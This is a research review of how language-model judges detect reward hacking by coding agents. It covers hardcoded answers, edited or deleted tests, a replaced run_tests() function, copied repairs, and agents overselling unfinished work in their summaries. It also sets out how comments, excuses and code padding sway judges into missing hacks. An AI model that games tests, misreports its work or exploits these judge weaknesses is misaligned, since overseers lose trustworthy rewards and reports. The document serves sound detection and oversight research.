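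The judge added less for plain hardcoding. All four hacks on the clear problems failed at least one test, and two failed even the visible tests because Claude Code had hardcoded only some of the cases. If the held-out tests had counted toward the reward, none of the four would have earned it. The judge could still distinguish these solutions from honest failures, which is useful if hacks are penalized but not if the judge can only veto a reward.

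The check for changed test files mostly flagged harmless behaviour. In several runs, Gemini deleted the test script after its solution had passed, probably because it had been trained to clean up after itself. In one run, it altered the script before its last test run. The researchers counted this as a hack, although the submitted solution was correct.

### Tests that contradict the task

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) obtained thousands of hacks in *ImpossibleBench* by making tasks that no honest solution can pass. They had a language model change existing tests to contradict the task description. In the `to_seconds` example, a changed test might require `2m` to give 121. The agents were told to follow the description and leave the tests alone, so any solution that passed had to be a hack and didn't need to be labelled by hand. The researchers made two impossible versions of each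 of 103 contest problems and 349 repository tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

The judges read the full transcript of each session and caught 86–89% of the hacks on the contest problems. On the repository tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 caught only 42–50% and the stronger Claude Opus 4 caught 57–65%, even though both were prompted to answer "cheating" whenever they were unsure.

One of the misses involved Django, a Python framework for building websites. The task was to stop using the outdated names of two database settings, but the changed test required the outdated name to take priority when both names were present. The agent, Claude Opus 4.1, wrote code that did this and justified it as backward compatibility. The judge, Claude Opus 4, accepted the justification, although its prompt gave this excuse as an example of cheating. Because the judge read the transcript, it saw the agent's argument as well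 as its actions. Comments in code can similarly sway a judge that reads only the code.

The judges also flagged some passing transcripts from the original benchmarks. When the researchers examined some of these by hand, most showed real cheating, so the share of flagged transcripts is only an upper limit on the false-alarm rate.

The low catch rate may also partly reflect disagreement about what counts as cheating. Gabor and colleagues point out that many of the hacks in ImpossibleBench correct a wrong test, which violates the agent's instructions but would please some developers. A judge that accepts such a correction is counted as having missed a hack.

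The nine remaining problems in EvilGenie raise the same difficulty. Their tests reject some valid answers or contain errors, and some of the problems are nearly impossible to pass without hacking. Codex hacked four of the nine and Claude Code hacked three, compared with about 1% and 2% of the clear problems. The judges also made most of their mistakes on these nine problems. GPT-5 flagged code that calculated the right answer and then hardcoded the number of decimal places each test required, which the researchers did not consider a hack. It also missed hacks on a problem with an incorrect test. GPT-5 could not see the tests, so code written to satisfy the incorrect one may have looked like an honest mistake.

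### Longer sessions and subtler hacks

*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) describes TRACE, a benchmark by the AI evaluation company Patronus AI. It contains 517 trajectories, of which 268 include a hack. Claude Opus 4.5 invented the trajectories, with instructions to make each hack subtle and let it emerge gradually, and three software engineers checked them. The average trajectory has 26 messages, including replies from an invented user.

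The best judge, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it read one trajectory at a time and 63% when it read several together. The researchers call this score the detection rate, but they define it as macro F1, not the share of hacks the judge catches. The F1 score for hacks combines the share of the judge's flags that are right with the share of hacks it finds. Macro F1 averages that score with the equivalent score for honest trajectories.

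Flipping a coin would give a macro F1 of about 50% on a dataset with this balance of hacks and honest trajectories. A judge that raised no false alarms could score 45% by catching only one hack in eight, or 63% by catching slightly more than a third. GPT-5.2 may have caught a larger share than that if it also raised false alarms. Claude Opus 4.5 raised no false alarms, but it missed most of the hacks, including many it had written itself.

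All the judges improved when they could compare trajectories. Claude Opus 4.5 improved the most, by 34 percentage points in groups of ten. The judges were also better at identifying the type of hack when most trajectories in the group contained no hack. GRPO already samples a group of solutions for each prompt, so a judge could compare them without extra sampling. However, once a policy has learned to hack a task, most of the group may be hacks, and the judges did worst on such groups.

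The judges' scores for naming the type of hack also varied with the type. They ranged from about 0.6 to 0.95 for what the researchers call syntactic hacks, such as editing tests or writing code for particular test cases, and from 0 to 0.4 for semantic hacks, such as using leaked information or manipulating style. These scores cover only hacks the judge had already detected, so they do not measure how many it missed. They do suggest that judges are better at classifying hardcoding and test tampering than cheats that depend on where information came from.

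When the researchers read the judges' reasoning, they found three common causes of misses. Some judges cleared a trajectory because the user in it had accepted the result. Others trusted an agent that was open about the flaws in its code, or attributed a hack to poor engineering. A majority vote of several models would probably not help much, because the three best judges agreed with one another on 91% of trajectories, about as often as a single model agreed with itself when run again.

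In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) measured how much a judge depends on the agent's own explanations. They instructed three models to look for ways to pass command-line tasks without solving them, and collected 3,632 successful hacks. GPT-5.4 then rated how suspicious each session was. The table shows the share of hacks it caught when the threshold was set to flag 5% of 2,352 honest sessions.

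| What the judge saw | Catch rate |
|---|---|
| The full session, including the agent's reasoning | 82% |
| The session with open mentions of hacking removed from the reasoning | 62% |
| Only the agent's actions and their results | 44% |

The 82% would probably be lower in ordinary use. According to *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026), which uses the same data, the judge in this condition could also see the instruction to hack, which was absent from the honest sessions. The 44% is the better estimate for an agent that does not explain what it is doing.

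### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Hacks | What the judge read | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gabor and colleagues | 4 on clear contest problems, without prompting | Problem and final code | Best judges caught all 4 |
| Zhong and colleagues | 193 on impossible contest problems | Full transcript | 86–89% caught |
| Zhong and colleagues | 2,371 on impossible repository tasks | Full transcript | 42–65% caught |
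| Deshpande and colleagues | 268 invented by a model | Full trajectory | Macro F1 of 45% singly, 63% in groups |
| Bercovich and colleagues | 3,632 by agents with instructions to hack | Full session or actions only | 82% or 44% caught at 5% false alarms |

The two ImpossibleBench rows give the clearest evidence that repository tasks are harder to judge. With the same prompt and the same method of making hacks, the catch rate was much lower on repository tasks than on contest problems. A lookup table is easy to spot in a single file, but in a repository the judge has to find a few suspicious lines among many files and know the project well enough to tell a workaround from a fix.

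In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same prompt and 5,021 items from six existing datasets. The best judge, Qwen 3.5 Flash, had an AUC of 0.96 and flagged 3.5% of the honest items, while GPT-5 Nano flagged 35%. Two of the datasets, TRACE and METR's MALT, consist of long sessions in which agents use tools. On these, the four strongest judges that covered all six datasets were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate than on the others, and their catch rates were 25 to 28 points lower. The judges and the prompt stayed the same, so the drop must come from the data. But the datasets differ in session length, types of hack and labelling method, so it is harder to say which feature is responsible.

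These judges also found blatant hacks easier to classify. The same four were right on 98–100% of items in which the hack replaced the code that calculates the reward, but on only 79–92% in the category that includes hardcoding and edited tests. Seeing the agent's reasoning along with the rest of the session helped Qwen Flash, raising its AUC from 0.95 to 0.98, but hurt a much smaller Qwen model, whose AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.78.

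How the hacks arose probably also affects how well judges catch them. In EvilGenie, the agents hacked without being asked to, and some of their attempts were too crude to pass the visible tests. The hacks in TRACE were designed to be subtle. A judge's record on crude hacks may not predict how well it performs once a policy has had practice at hacking.

The definition of a hack can change the results by more than the choice of judge. GPT-5 labelled 4.5% of Claude Sonnet 4's solutions in EvilGenie as hacks, but the figure rises to 25.3% if heuristics count too. A developer who wants general code has good reason to penalise heuristics. But a heuristic can be an honest attempt at a problem the policy cannot solve, and many of those in EvilGenie failed the visible tests anyway.

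### When hacks are rare

Even an accurate judge can be wrong about most of the solutions it flags when hacks are rare. Suppose that 1,000 solutions pass the tests and 20 of them are hacks. A judge that catches 90% of hacks and wrongly flags 5% of legitimate solutions would flag 18 of the hacks and 49 of the 980 legitimate solutions. Only 18 of its 67 flags, or 27%, would be correct.

In general, if b is the share of hacks among the solutions, r the catch rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are right is

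br / (br + (1 − b)f)

The table gives catch rates at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The lower rate is from Terminal Wrench, for a judge that sees only the agent's actions.

| Share of hacks | Catch rate 90% | Catch rate 44% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 27% | 15% |
| 10% | 67% | 49% |
| 30% | 89% | 79% |

The first row is close to a real case. Gabor and colleagues cite METR's evaluation of GPT-5, which found 18 hacks in 789 runs. They also cite error rates for METR's judge, which missed one hack in six and flagged 4.6% of honest runs. If those rates apply to the same runs, the judge flagged about 15 hacks and 35 honest runs, so about 30% of its flags were correct.

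In the example of 1,000 solutions, screening leaves 933, of which two are hacks. This cuts the share of hacks from 2% to 0.2% but discards 5% of the honest solutions. A penalty would also teach the policy to avoid whatever the 49 wrongly flagged honest solutions have in common. If the judge keeps mistaking required exceptions, such as the line that returns -1 for `never`, for special-casing, the policy may learn to leave them out. A developer who uses the number of flags to estimate how often the policy cheats would get 6.7%, more than three times the true rate.

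The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1.8% for half of the flags in this example to be right. Alternatively, a human could review the 67 flagged solutions instead of all 1,000. Human review is practical for an audit but too slow for training, which requires rewards within minutes.

### What the finished code cannot show

Even a capable judge has no basis for flagging a copied repair if it reads only the finished code and not the trajectory, which contains the evidence of copying. The copied code may be the maintainers' own work and pass the held-out tests too.

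The table gives the full results of the Qwen Team's automated review of training trajectories, which show how copying and other behaviours relate to reward. The last column is a rough assessment of whether a judge could detect each behaviour from the project's final state.

| Behaviour | Share of trajectories | Pass rate | Visible in the final state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieving the existing solution | 4.32% | 72.34% | no |
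| Looking up a repair elsewhere | 7.03% | 61.69% | no |
| Searching the project's history | 21.11% | 56.55% | no |
| Tailoring the patch to the evaluator | 8.78% | 56.39% | sometimes |
| Overfitting to visible tests | 30.00% | 51.62% | usually |
| Tampering with expected test results | 3.69% | 47.29% | if the judge sees the test files |
| Tampering with the test-running program | 8.25% | 41.47% | if the judge sees the program |
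| All trajectories | 100% | 59.99% | |

Only two behaviours have above-average pass rates, and neither leaves a trace in the code. Passes that involved retrieving the solution work out to about 5% of all rewarded passes. The correlation between retrieval and passing is weak (0.05) and doesn't prove that retrieval caused the extra passes, because the solutions that are easiest to find may belong to easier tasks. Still, rewarding these passes gives the policy some incentive to search more often, so the team added a monitor that reads trajectories during training.

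Copying can be far more common when solutions are easy to find. In *Shortcutting the Fix* (Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a panel of three language models read complete trajectories from agents that had internet access while working on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of 300 real repository issues. One agent, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, passed the tests in 89.6% of its runs. The panel judged that 72.1% of the agent's runs both passed and benefited from a successful shortcut, which is about four in five of its passing runs.

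The researchers then added an instruction to write the solution independently. The same model's pass rate fell to 76.9%, but the share of runs that passed without a detected shortcut rose from 17.5% to 71.2%. The agent could have written most of the repairs it had been copying. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of original tasks, the agents tried shortcuts in 55–89% of runs under the standard instructions, but at most 7.7% of runs passed using one, presumably because there was less to find.

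Judges that read trajectories make mistakes too. Human reviewers of one model's trajectories agreed with the panel of judges on 87.8% of verdicts about whether the agent had attempted a shortcut, and on 82.3% about whether the shortcut had worked. Agreement was highest where nearly every trajectory contained an attempt, which makes agreement easier.

Agents look for existing solutions even when those solutions have been removed. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave eight models 20 tasks from three large projects: the Linux kernel, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM. The agents had read-only access to the code and no internet access, and Gui had removed all later versions of the code. Nearly every model still searched for an existing solution in the project's history, in its internal storage or elsewhere on the machine. At least one model searched on every task except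 two minor ones, correcting an email address and adding a file-type label. A ninth model, Claude Opus 4.8, served as a baseline. The only listed suspicious behaviour it showed was querying installed software, on a task about a build failure where Gui considers such queries normal.

Because all these searches failed, the models' answers had to come from their own analysis or memory. A judge of the finished answers would see no sign of the searches. The study gives little idea of how common the behaviour is in ordinary work, because Gui chose tasks hard enough to provoke it and reports which behaviours occurred at least once in three runs, not how often they occurred. Some actions counted as cheating, such as listing installed libraries, also have innocent uses, and an agent that cannot edit files has little to do except look around.

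Gui interprets the searching as a habit from training environments that contained the answers. This is plausible, but the study did not train any models. Gui also found that harder tasks attracted more attempts, but Zhong and colleagues found that agents cheated more often on impossible versions of easy tasks. They suggest that even cheating takes longer when the agent first has to understand a complicated project. They counted only cheats that passed, so both findings may be right, since agents could try more often on hard tasks but succeed more often on easy ones.

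A judge that reads the trajectory also needs a rule about which sources an agent may use. Gui counts a repair remembered from training data as honest work, while Ludwig and colleagues count it as a shortcut. *CheatBench* (2026) counts a failed search for the solution as cheating, but doesn't count coming across the solution by accident unless the agent then uses it. Programmers routinely consult a project's history for legitimate reasons, so without clear instructions a judge could flag many of the 21% of the Qwen Team's trajectories in which the agent searched that history, or none of them.

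## How accurate are judges of code, and what sways them?

When a judge's grade counts toward the reward, the judge scores every solution, so it also has to tell good honest code from bad honest code. Researchers measure how well it does this by comparing its verdicts with people's preferences or with test results. They also change only a program's appearance and check whether the verdict changes.

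### Ranking models and comparing single pages

The Qwen Team's rubric judge for web pages agreed closely with people on one of two measures and poorly on the other. For *The Verification Horizon*, eight models built pages for 671 tasks. The judge used the source code and screenshots to score every item on the task's checklist from 0 to 10. The team compared the judge's ranking of the eight models with the human ranking, and its verdicts on individual pairs of pages with human verdicts on the same pairs.

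| Judge | Correlation of the rankings | Pairs of models in the same order | Agreement on single comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Max | 0.905 | 25 of 28 | 34–36% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 0.81 | 24 of 28 | 40–41% |

The ranking is a much easier test because it averages over hundreds of tasks. Suppose one model is better than another, and the judge prefers its page on just 55% of tasks, which is barely better than chance on any one task. Over 671 tasks, the judge would still rank the better model first more than 99% of the time, provided its errors on different tasks are independent.

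Training depends on individual comparisons because each GRPO update uses only a handful of verdicts about one task. These comparisons are probably harder to judge correctly than those in the Qwen Team's test, since all the solutions come from one policy and tend to be similar. Random errors mainly slow learning because they partly cancel over thousands of updates, unlike errors that always favour the same feature, such as long code.

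The figures of 34% to 41% probably understate how good the judge is. If every comparison had a winner, random guessing would match people's choices half the time, and a judge that did worse than that could hardly rank the models almost as people do. Ties are the likely explanation. The team gives no rule for counting them, but if people called 40% of the comparisons a tie, the judge, whose score combines about 26 items, might almost never do so. Even if it was right on 60% of the remaining comparisons, it would then agree with people on only 36% of the total. Ties in the judge's own scores could also lower the figure. A stricter prompt, which spread the scores out more, raised agreement by one to two points, as expected if such ties were part of the cause. The percentages therefore do not show how often the judge is right about a single page.

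The two judges agreed with each other more often than with people, putting 27 of the 28 pairs of models in the same order, so the three pairs on which Qwen3.6-Max differed from people were among the four on which Qwen3.7-Plus did. Both judges come from the same developer, and using one to check the other would have confirmed these three disagreements instead of correcting them.

### A checklist written from inside the repository

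Researchers can compare a judge's scores for repairs to existing software with test results. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) did this in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* for a judge that uses a checklist tailored to each repository. They work at Scale AI, which supplies training data and evaluations.

An agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, starts with the description of the problem and a copy of the repository as it was before the repair. It has up to 30 turns to search the files and read the relevant code, and it cannot see the real repair or the hidden tests. It then writes a checklist under four headings:

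- whether the edits are confined to what the repair needs
- whether they meet the stated requirements
- whether the patch avoids cheating and careless changes, such as weakened tests
- whether the code should run as intended

Each criterion has a weight from 1 to 3. A second model, GPT-5, reads the patch and marks each criterion as met or not met. The score is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all criteria.

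A short checklist for `to_seconds` could have four items: the code adds up every number and unit (weight 3), it contains no answers copied from the tests (weight 3), the patch changes only this function (weight 2), and the code runs without syntax errors (weight 1). The lookup table meets only the last two, so it scores 3/9, or 0.33, while the general solution meets all four and scores 1.

Exploring the repository makes the criteria more specific. For one task, a model that saw only the problem description wrote a criterion requiring a change to whichever file generates the HTML for a certain feature. The agent that had explored the code wrote one requiring a change to the `KeyboardTransform` class in `transforms.py`, which is much easier to check.

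To test the scores, the researchers had two Qwen models make 16 attempts at each task in SWE-bench Verified. Each method in the table picked one attempt per task, and the figures show the percentage of tasks where that attempt passed the hidden tests.

| How the attempt was chosen | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6 | 39.6 |
| Most similar to the other attempts | 33.2 | 47.6 |
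| Judge estimates correctness directly | 37.1 | 50.2 |
| Tests written by an agent | 33.6 | 49.0 |
| Similarity to an agent's own repair | 35.0 | 49.6 |
| Checklist written by an agent | 40.6 | 54.2 |
| Perfect choice | 51.4 | 65.6 |

The checklist closed about 60% of the gap between a random and a perfect choice, but it beat the direct judge by only 3.5 points for Qwen3-32B and 4 for Qwen3-Coder. When Claude wrote the checklist without access to the repository, the result fell by 4 points for Qwen3-32B and 1.4 for Qwen3-Coder. That put Qwen3-32B slightly below the direct judge, so its advantage came from exploring the code rather than from having a checklist.

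The model that writes the checklist matters more than the one that applies it. On Qwen3-Coder's patches, checklists written by Qwen3-32B led to a success rate of about 43%, not far above random choice. Replacing GPT-5 with the smaller GPT-5 mini as the grader lowered the success rate by less than 2 points. The criteria are narrow enough that grading is fairly mechanical. When GPT-5 graded 100 of Claude's criteria five times each, its answer changed on only two.

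Across all of Qwen3-32B's attempts, the scores predicted whether a patch passes with an AUC of 0.886. This is higher than SWE-RM's AUC, but the two judges scored different patches. The figure also pools patches from all the tasks. Patches for easy tasks are usually better, so a judge can raise its AUC by scoring them higher. Training with GRPO depends on the judge separating patches for the same task, which the table comes closer to testing.

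Raghavendra and colleagues also examined patches that passed the tests but scored below 0.7. On a sample of 100 tasks, 54% of the criticisms behind these low scores were useful, most often because the patch treated a symptom or missed an unusual case. The other 46% were redundant, contradicted the task, or required one particular fix. However, GPT-5 sorted the criticisms, and it had also graded the patches. The maintainers' own repairs, which all pass the tests, averaged only 0.82 on Claude's checklists, mainly because they edited a different place from the one named in the checklist. A policy trained on these scores would lose reward for some good repairs, though the researchers used the scores only to choose among finished patches.

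### Finding the correct program

Contest problems come with extensive tests, which makes larger comparisons of judges possible. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 judges on 5,352 pairs of answers. Each pair has one correct and one incorrect answer from the same model, and the judge has to pick the correct one without running any code. The answers are new programs in some pairs and repairs in others. In the rest, they are tests, and the judge has to decide which one states the right output. The table shows accuracy in per cent for five of the judges. Guessing would score 50%.

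| Judge | Programs | Repairs | Tests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.0 | 84.9 | 79.5 | 82.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79.2 | 83.3 | 77.3 | 79.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.2 | 71.5 | 54.1 | 65.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.3 | 65.9 | 53.2 | 59.1 |
| Self-Taught-70B | 57.4 | 59.9 | 51.7 | 56.4 |

The best judges are all models that reason at length before they answer. Qwen3-8B, a small general-purpose reasoning model, beat Self-Taught-70B, which is almost nine times larger and was specially trained as a judge. Reasoning through the code seems to help more than training on preferences. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 82% reflects the state of judges in mid-2025, and the model has had several successors since.

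Programs by stronger models were harder to judge. Twelve judges averaged 79% accuracy on programs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 62% on programs by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The benchmark includes only problems that the model that wrote the programs solved in some attempts but not others, and these problems are harder when the model is stronger. Similarly, as the policy improves during training, the groups that still contain both right and wrong solutions come from harder tasks, so a fixed judge may become less accurate just when its grade matters more.

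Swapping the order of the two answers changed some judges' accuracy by as much as 14 points, although Gemini 2.5 Pro was fairly stable. Scoring one solution at a time avoids this order effect, but judges then have trouble separating similar programs. When ten judges rated programs individually from 1 to 5, they gave both programs in a pair the same score about half the time. QwQ-32B, for example, tied on 47% of pairs, scored the correct program higher on 46% and scored the wrong one higher on 7%. With ties broken at random, its accuracy would have been 69%, compared with 77% when it judged both programs together.

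In training, such ties waste comparisons but don't add bias, and a longer scale or a weighted checklist would probably break some of them. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a model trained on the output of DeepSeek's R1, did worse. It preferred the wrong program on 31% of pairs and the right one on only 21%, so its scores would push a policy in the wrong direction more often than the right one.

The Qwen Team tested 2026 models as judges of much larger programs. It used 104 specifications of whole software projects, with up to four attempts at each by various models. An agentic judge inspected and scored each attempt, and the team checked the scores against the original project's tests. Claude Opus 4.7 gave its top score to the attempt with the best test results on 70% of the specifications, Qwen 3.7 Plus on 67% and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 55%. Wrong choices tended to be only slightly worse than the best attempt.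 On average, Opus 4.7's choice passed a share of the tests only 5 percentage points below the best attempt's.

Opus 4.7 was also the most consistent, whereas the figure for Qwen 3.7 Plus varied by about 10 points in either direction when the team repeated the evaluation. Four rounds of prompt improvements raised the accuracy of an earlier Qwen judge to 67%, but a fifth version with long lists of prohibited commands lowered it to 60%.

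### Six changes that should not matter

Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, tested whether superficial features of a program affect a judge's verdict. They took 2,000 human-written solutions to beginners' contest problems: 200 correct and 200 incorrect in each of C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go. After removing all comments, they asked six judges whether each program was correct. They then made six changes that don't affect the program's behaviour, one at a time, and asked again.

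The table shows the percentage of Java programs that two of the judges classified correctly.

| Change | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, correct programs | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, incorrect programs | GPT-4o, correct programs | GPT-4o, incorrect programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.7 | 84.8 | 86.5 | 63.3 |
| Comment: "correct code" | 79.3 | 65.5 | 91.8 | 51.0 |
| Comment: an expert wrote this | 63.0 | 84.5 | 87.0 | 59.0 |
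| Comment: a beginner wrote this | 52.2 | 88.5 | 80.1 | 67.3 |
| Comments that misdescribe the task | 43.2 | 86.3 | 59.8 | 78.5 |
| Variables renamed to random letters | 70.8 | 75.0 | 84.8 | 55.8 |
| An unused function added | 65.3 | 78.5 | 81.5 | 58.8 |

The two-word comment raised the share of incorrect programs that Claude accepted from 15.2% to 34.5%. Claude also accepted more of the correct ones, so the average of its accuracy on correct and incorrect programs barely changed, from 73.3% to 72.4%. The comment lowered Claude's standard for accepting a program but barely affected its ability to tell good programs from bad. If every solution in a training group carried the comment, the advantages might change little, but if only some did, those solutions would gain on the others without being any better.

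Comments that misdescribed the task had the largest effect in the other direction, raising the share of the correct Java programs that GPT-4o rejected from 13.5% to 40%. Larger models were not reliably harder to sway. Averaged over the five languages, these comments shifted GPT-4o's accuracy by 20.8 points and the smaller GPT-4o mini's by 16.1.

The researchers studied the last two changes more closely with Gemini 2.0 Flash and Python. Random single-letter variable names made the judge slightly harsher, but random names of two or more letters made it more lenient, increasingly so as they got longer. People generally find such names harder to read. Adding many unused functions also made the judge more lenient. With eight of them, Gemini accepted 89% of the correct programs, up from 80%, but recognised only 47% of the incorrect ones, down from 64%.

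Asking Gemini to write test cases before giving its verdict did not solve the problem. Only the prompt changed, so Gemini had to work out the test results by reasoning instead of running the tests. The average shift on incorrect programs fell from 8.4 points to 4.1, but the "correct code" comment still raised acceptance of correct programs by 8 points and lowered recognition of incorrect ones by 7. The new prompt also lowered Gemini's accuracy on unchanged programs from 72% to 67%.

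All six judges date from 2024 or early 2025, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to current models. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested related cues on two small Qwen models and a GPT-based judge. They left the code unchanged and added a note about each answer to the judge's prompt, for instance that one was a refined revision and the other an unrefined draft. Accuracy tended to rise when the note favoured the right answer and fall when it favoured the wrong one. The GPT-based judge's accuracy fell most, from 77% to 63%, when it was choosing between tests and the note described one answer as having rich formatting and engaging trivia. Irrelevant labels could still sway a judge in 2026, then, but a judge may give more weight to a note in its prompt than to a comment in the code, and neither study covers the strongest judges now in use.

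### Is it sycophancy?

These faults in judges of code have different remedies, and the evidence for them is uneven. Calling them all sycophancy toward plausible-looking code lumps them together under a word that, for chatbots, means telling users what they want to hear.

The best-supported bias is deference to what the author says. Besides the "correct code" comment, the evidence includes the Django case from ImpossibleBench, in which Claude Opus 4 accepted the agent's excuse of backward compatibility. In 2026, the Qwen Team saw its agentic judge defend the author's code by dismissing failed tests on the grounds that the program's different behaviour was acceptable. The author's status seems to matter little, however. In the Java results, a comment that an expert had written the code moved Claude's verdicts by about 1 point, while the anonymous claim that the code was correct moved them by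 18 to 19, apparently because Claude treated the claim as evidence.

An obvious remedy is to remove comments before judging. In Jiang and colleagues' benchmark, where the comments were ordinary ones, removing them lowered accuracy by only about 1 point on average, and Claude Sonnet 4 became slightly more accurate. A judge of readability needs the comments, so a developer could have the judge read the code twice, once without comments to assess correctness and special-casing, and once with them to assess readability. The keys of a lookup table remain visible in both readings.

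The evidence that judges favor longer or apparently more complex code is weaker. The clearest results, on long names and many unused functions, come from one judge and one language. A single unused function had no consistent effect across the six judges. The experiment cannot separate length from complexity, since adding functions increases both. Length may matter more in training, where a policy can learn what a particular judge scores highly.

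Judges may plausibly prefer code written in their own style, but these experiments don't prove it. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) mentions this preference as a known problem of language-model judges in general. CodeJudgeBench cannot detect it because both answers in a pair come from the same model. *Bias in the Loop* includes a note telling the judge that its own model family wrote one of the answers, which tests the effect of a label rather than style. A direct test would pair equally correct programs by different models and check whether each judge favours its own. This matters in practice because developers like the Qwen Team use their own models to judge their own models.

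Much of what looks like sycophancy may be a failure to follow the program's logic. GPT-4o accepted 37% of the incorrect Java programs when they had no comments and their original variable names. Adding the "correct code" comment raised this to 49%, so about three quarters of the false acceptances would have happened without it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected 38% of the correct programs, which is hard to reconcile with a general bias toward approval. Judges also scored lowest on CodeJudgeBench's tests, where they had no program to sway them and had to work out the right output from the problem statement.

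Better reasoning helps with this fault, as the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4 suggests, but running the code is more dependable. The Qwen Team found that its agentic judge often just read the code and passed programs that looked plausible but were wrong, so the team changed the prompt to make the judge run tests. At first, the judge tested individual functions and missed import errors that kept projects from starting, so the next version required it to check the whole program.

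### When the judge reads the agent's summary

An agent that works on a repository usually finishes with a message describing what it has done. A judge that reads this message along with the code also sees any false claims in it. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) gives some idea of how often such claims occur in ordinary use. Zhang works at Transluce, which studies the behaviour of AI systems, and examined about 8,600 real coding sessions from the public dataset SWE-chat and from Transluce's own work.

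A language-model judge used a detailed rubric to detect overselling, such as calling unfinished work complete or concealing errors. It marked a case as severe if the overselling was blatant and persistent or had serious consequences. The judge found severe overselling in 1.8% of the public sessions, or about 86 of 4,788, but in 0.1% of Transluce's own. The headline figure of around 2% applies only to the public data. Neither figure includes milder exaggeration, and the rubric was designed mainly to avoid false alarms in severe cases, so the true rates could be higher.

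In one session, the agent was asked to update a set of tests and deleted one that kept failing. It mentioned the deletion in its reasoning, but in its final message it reported, with a green tick, that the tests had been converted, and it listed 16 converted tests in the file from which it had removed one. A judge that read only this message could not know that a test was missing. If the judge also read the patch, it could find the deletion, but it would have to spot it among many legitimate edits, despite the agent's claim that the work was complete.

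Even a 1.8% rate of overselling matters more than it looks, because the oversold solutions are the ones that fall short. They most need a low grade, but their summaries present them as deserving a high one.

Raghavendra and colleagues avoid the problem by showing their judge only the task, the checklist and the final patch, partly because earlier work had found that an agent's reasoning can unduly influence a judge. But agents often admit in their reasoning that they cheated, and the judge in Terminal Wrench caught far fewer hacks without that reasoning. In Zhang's example, too, the admission was in the reasoning and the false claim was in the summary. A rubric could require the judge to use the agent's admissions as evidence but check its assurances against the patch and the recorded test output.

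## Does penalising flagged code stop the cheating during training?

A judge may catch a smaller share of hacks once a policy trains against it than it did on finished samples. Experiments with a small model show that penalising flagged code can keep hacking from taking hold, but that this often fails when the judge has only a general description of hacking and training runs longer.

### A loophole that every run found

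Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025), in *Steering RL Training*, built a set of programming tasks with one deliberate flaw. Their policy was Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off to save computation. It had to solve medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. Each prompt mentioned in passing that a function called `run_tests()` would evaluate the solution. It did not mention that a solution could include its own function of that name, which would replace the real one. For the `to_seconds` task, such a hack might look like this:

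```python
def to_seconds(text):
    return 0

def run_tests():
    print("45s ->", to_seconds("45s"))
```

The new `run_tests()` prints a result without comparing it with the right answer, so it cannot fail. The solution earns the full reward of 3.5, with 3 for passing the tests and 0.5 for correctly formatted code. An honest solution that fails gets only the 0.5.

The researchers trained the policy with GRPO for 200 updates, each using 16 solutions to each of 16 problems. Before training, the model tried to replace the test function in 0.09% of its solutions. In every run without a safeguard, the policy found the loophole, usually after 80 to 100 updates. After training, about 79% of its solutions to new problems were hacks, which passed their own version of the tests but failed the real ones. Another 14% were correct but replaced the tests anyway. The researchers renamed the test function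 for this evaluation, for example to `verify_answer`, so the policy had learned to do more than write one particular name.

The hacks were surprisingly varied for such a small model. Some replacement functions returned immediately without testing anything. Others checked only a few cases whose answers the policy had hardcoded, or contained wrong tests that matched a wrong solution. Some of this could have been confusion about what the function was for. In a single run whose prompt explained that the function raises an error when a test fails, the hacking rate after training was only about 21%, so confusion may explain part of the 79%, but probably not all of it.

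### Penalties and screening compared

Because the researchers had the real tests, they knew which solutions were hacks and could measure how well a safeguard worked. They added a monitor, meaning anything that flags suspected hacks, and used its flags in one of two ways. The penalty subtracted 3 from a flagged solution's reward, and screening left the solution out of the update. They compared five monitors:

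- a perfect monitor based on the real tests
- the same monitor with random errors, so that it was right 90% of the time
- a version that was right 70% of the time
- a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activations
- a judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, which read the prompt and the solution and answered 1 or 0

The judge had a lot of help from its instructions, which listed typical hacks, including replacing the evaluation function and printing results instead of checking them. They also told it to assume that code comments did not describe the code faithfully.

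| Monitor | Accuracy during training | Hacking with the penalty | Hacking with screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | about 0% | 0.9% |
| Probe | 80% in the penalty runs | 0% | took hold in 1 of 3 runs |
| Judge | about 50% | no run above 20% | took hold in 2 of 3 runs |

With the perfect monitor, both methods worked, and the policy ended up slightly better at honest programming than one trained without the loophole. Screening still left some hacking, which is odd because no hack ever contributed to an update. This is probably because the monitor flagged only solutions that could not pass without the fake tests. Correct solutions that also replaced `run_tests()` kept their full reward, so the policy could still learn to replace the function.

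In Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues studied how learning to hack can lead a much larger model to misbehave in other ways. According to *Steering RL Training*, they found that penalising hacks with a perfect monitor was effective against this spread. That result concerns the side effects of hacking and does not show how well an imperfect judge would do.

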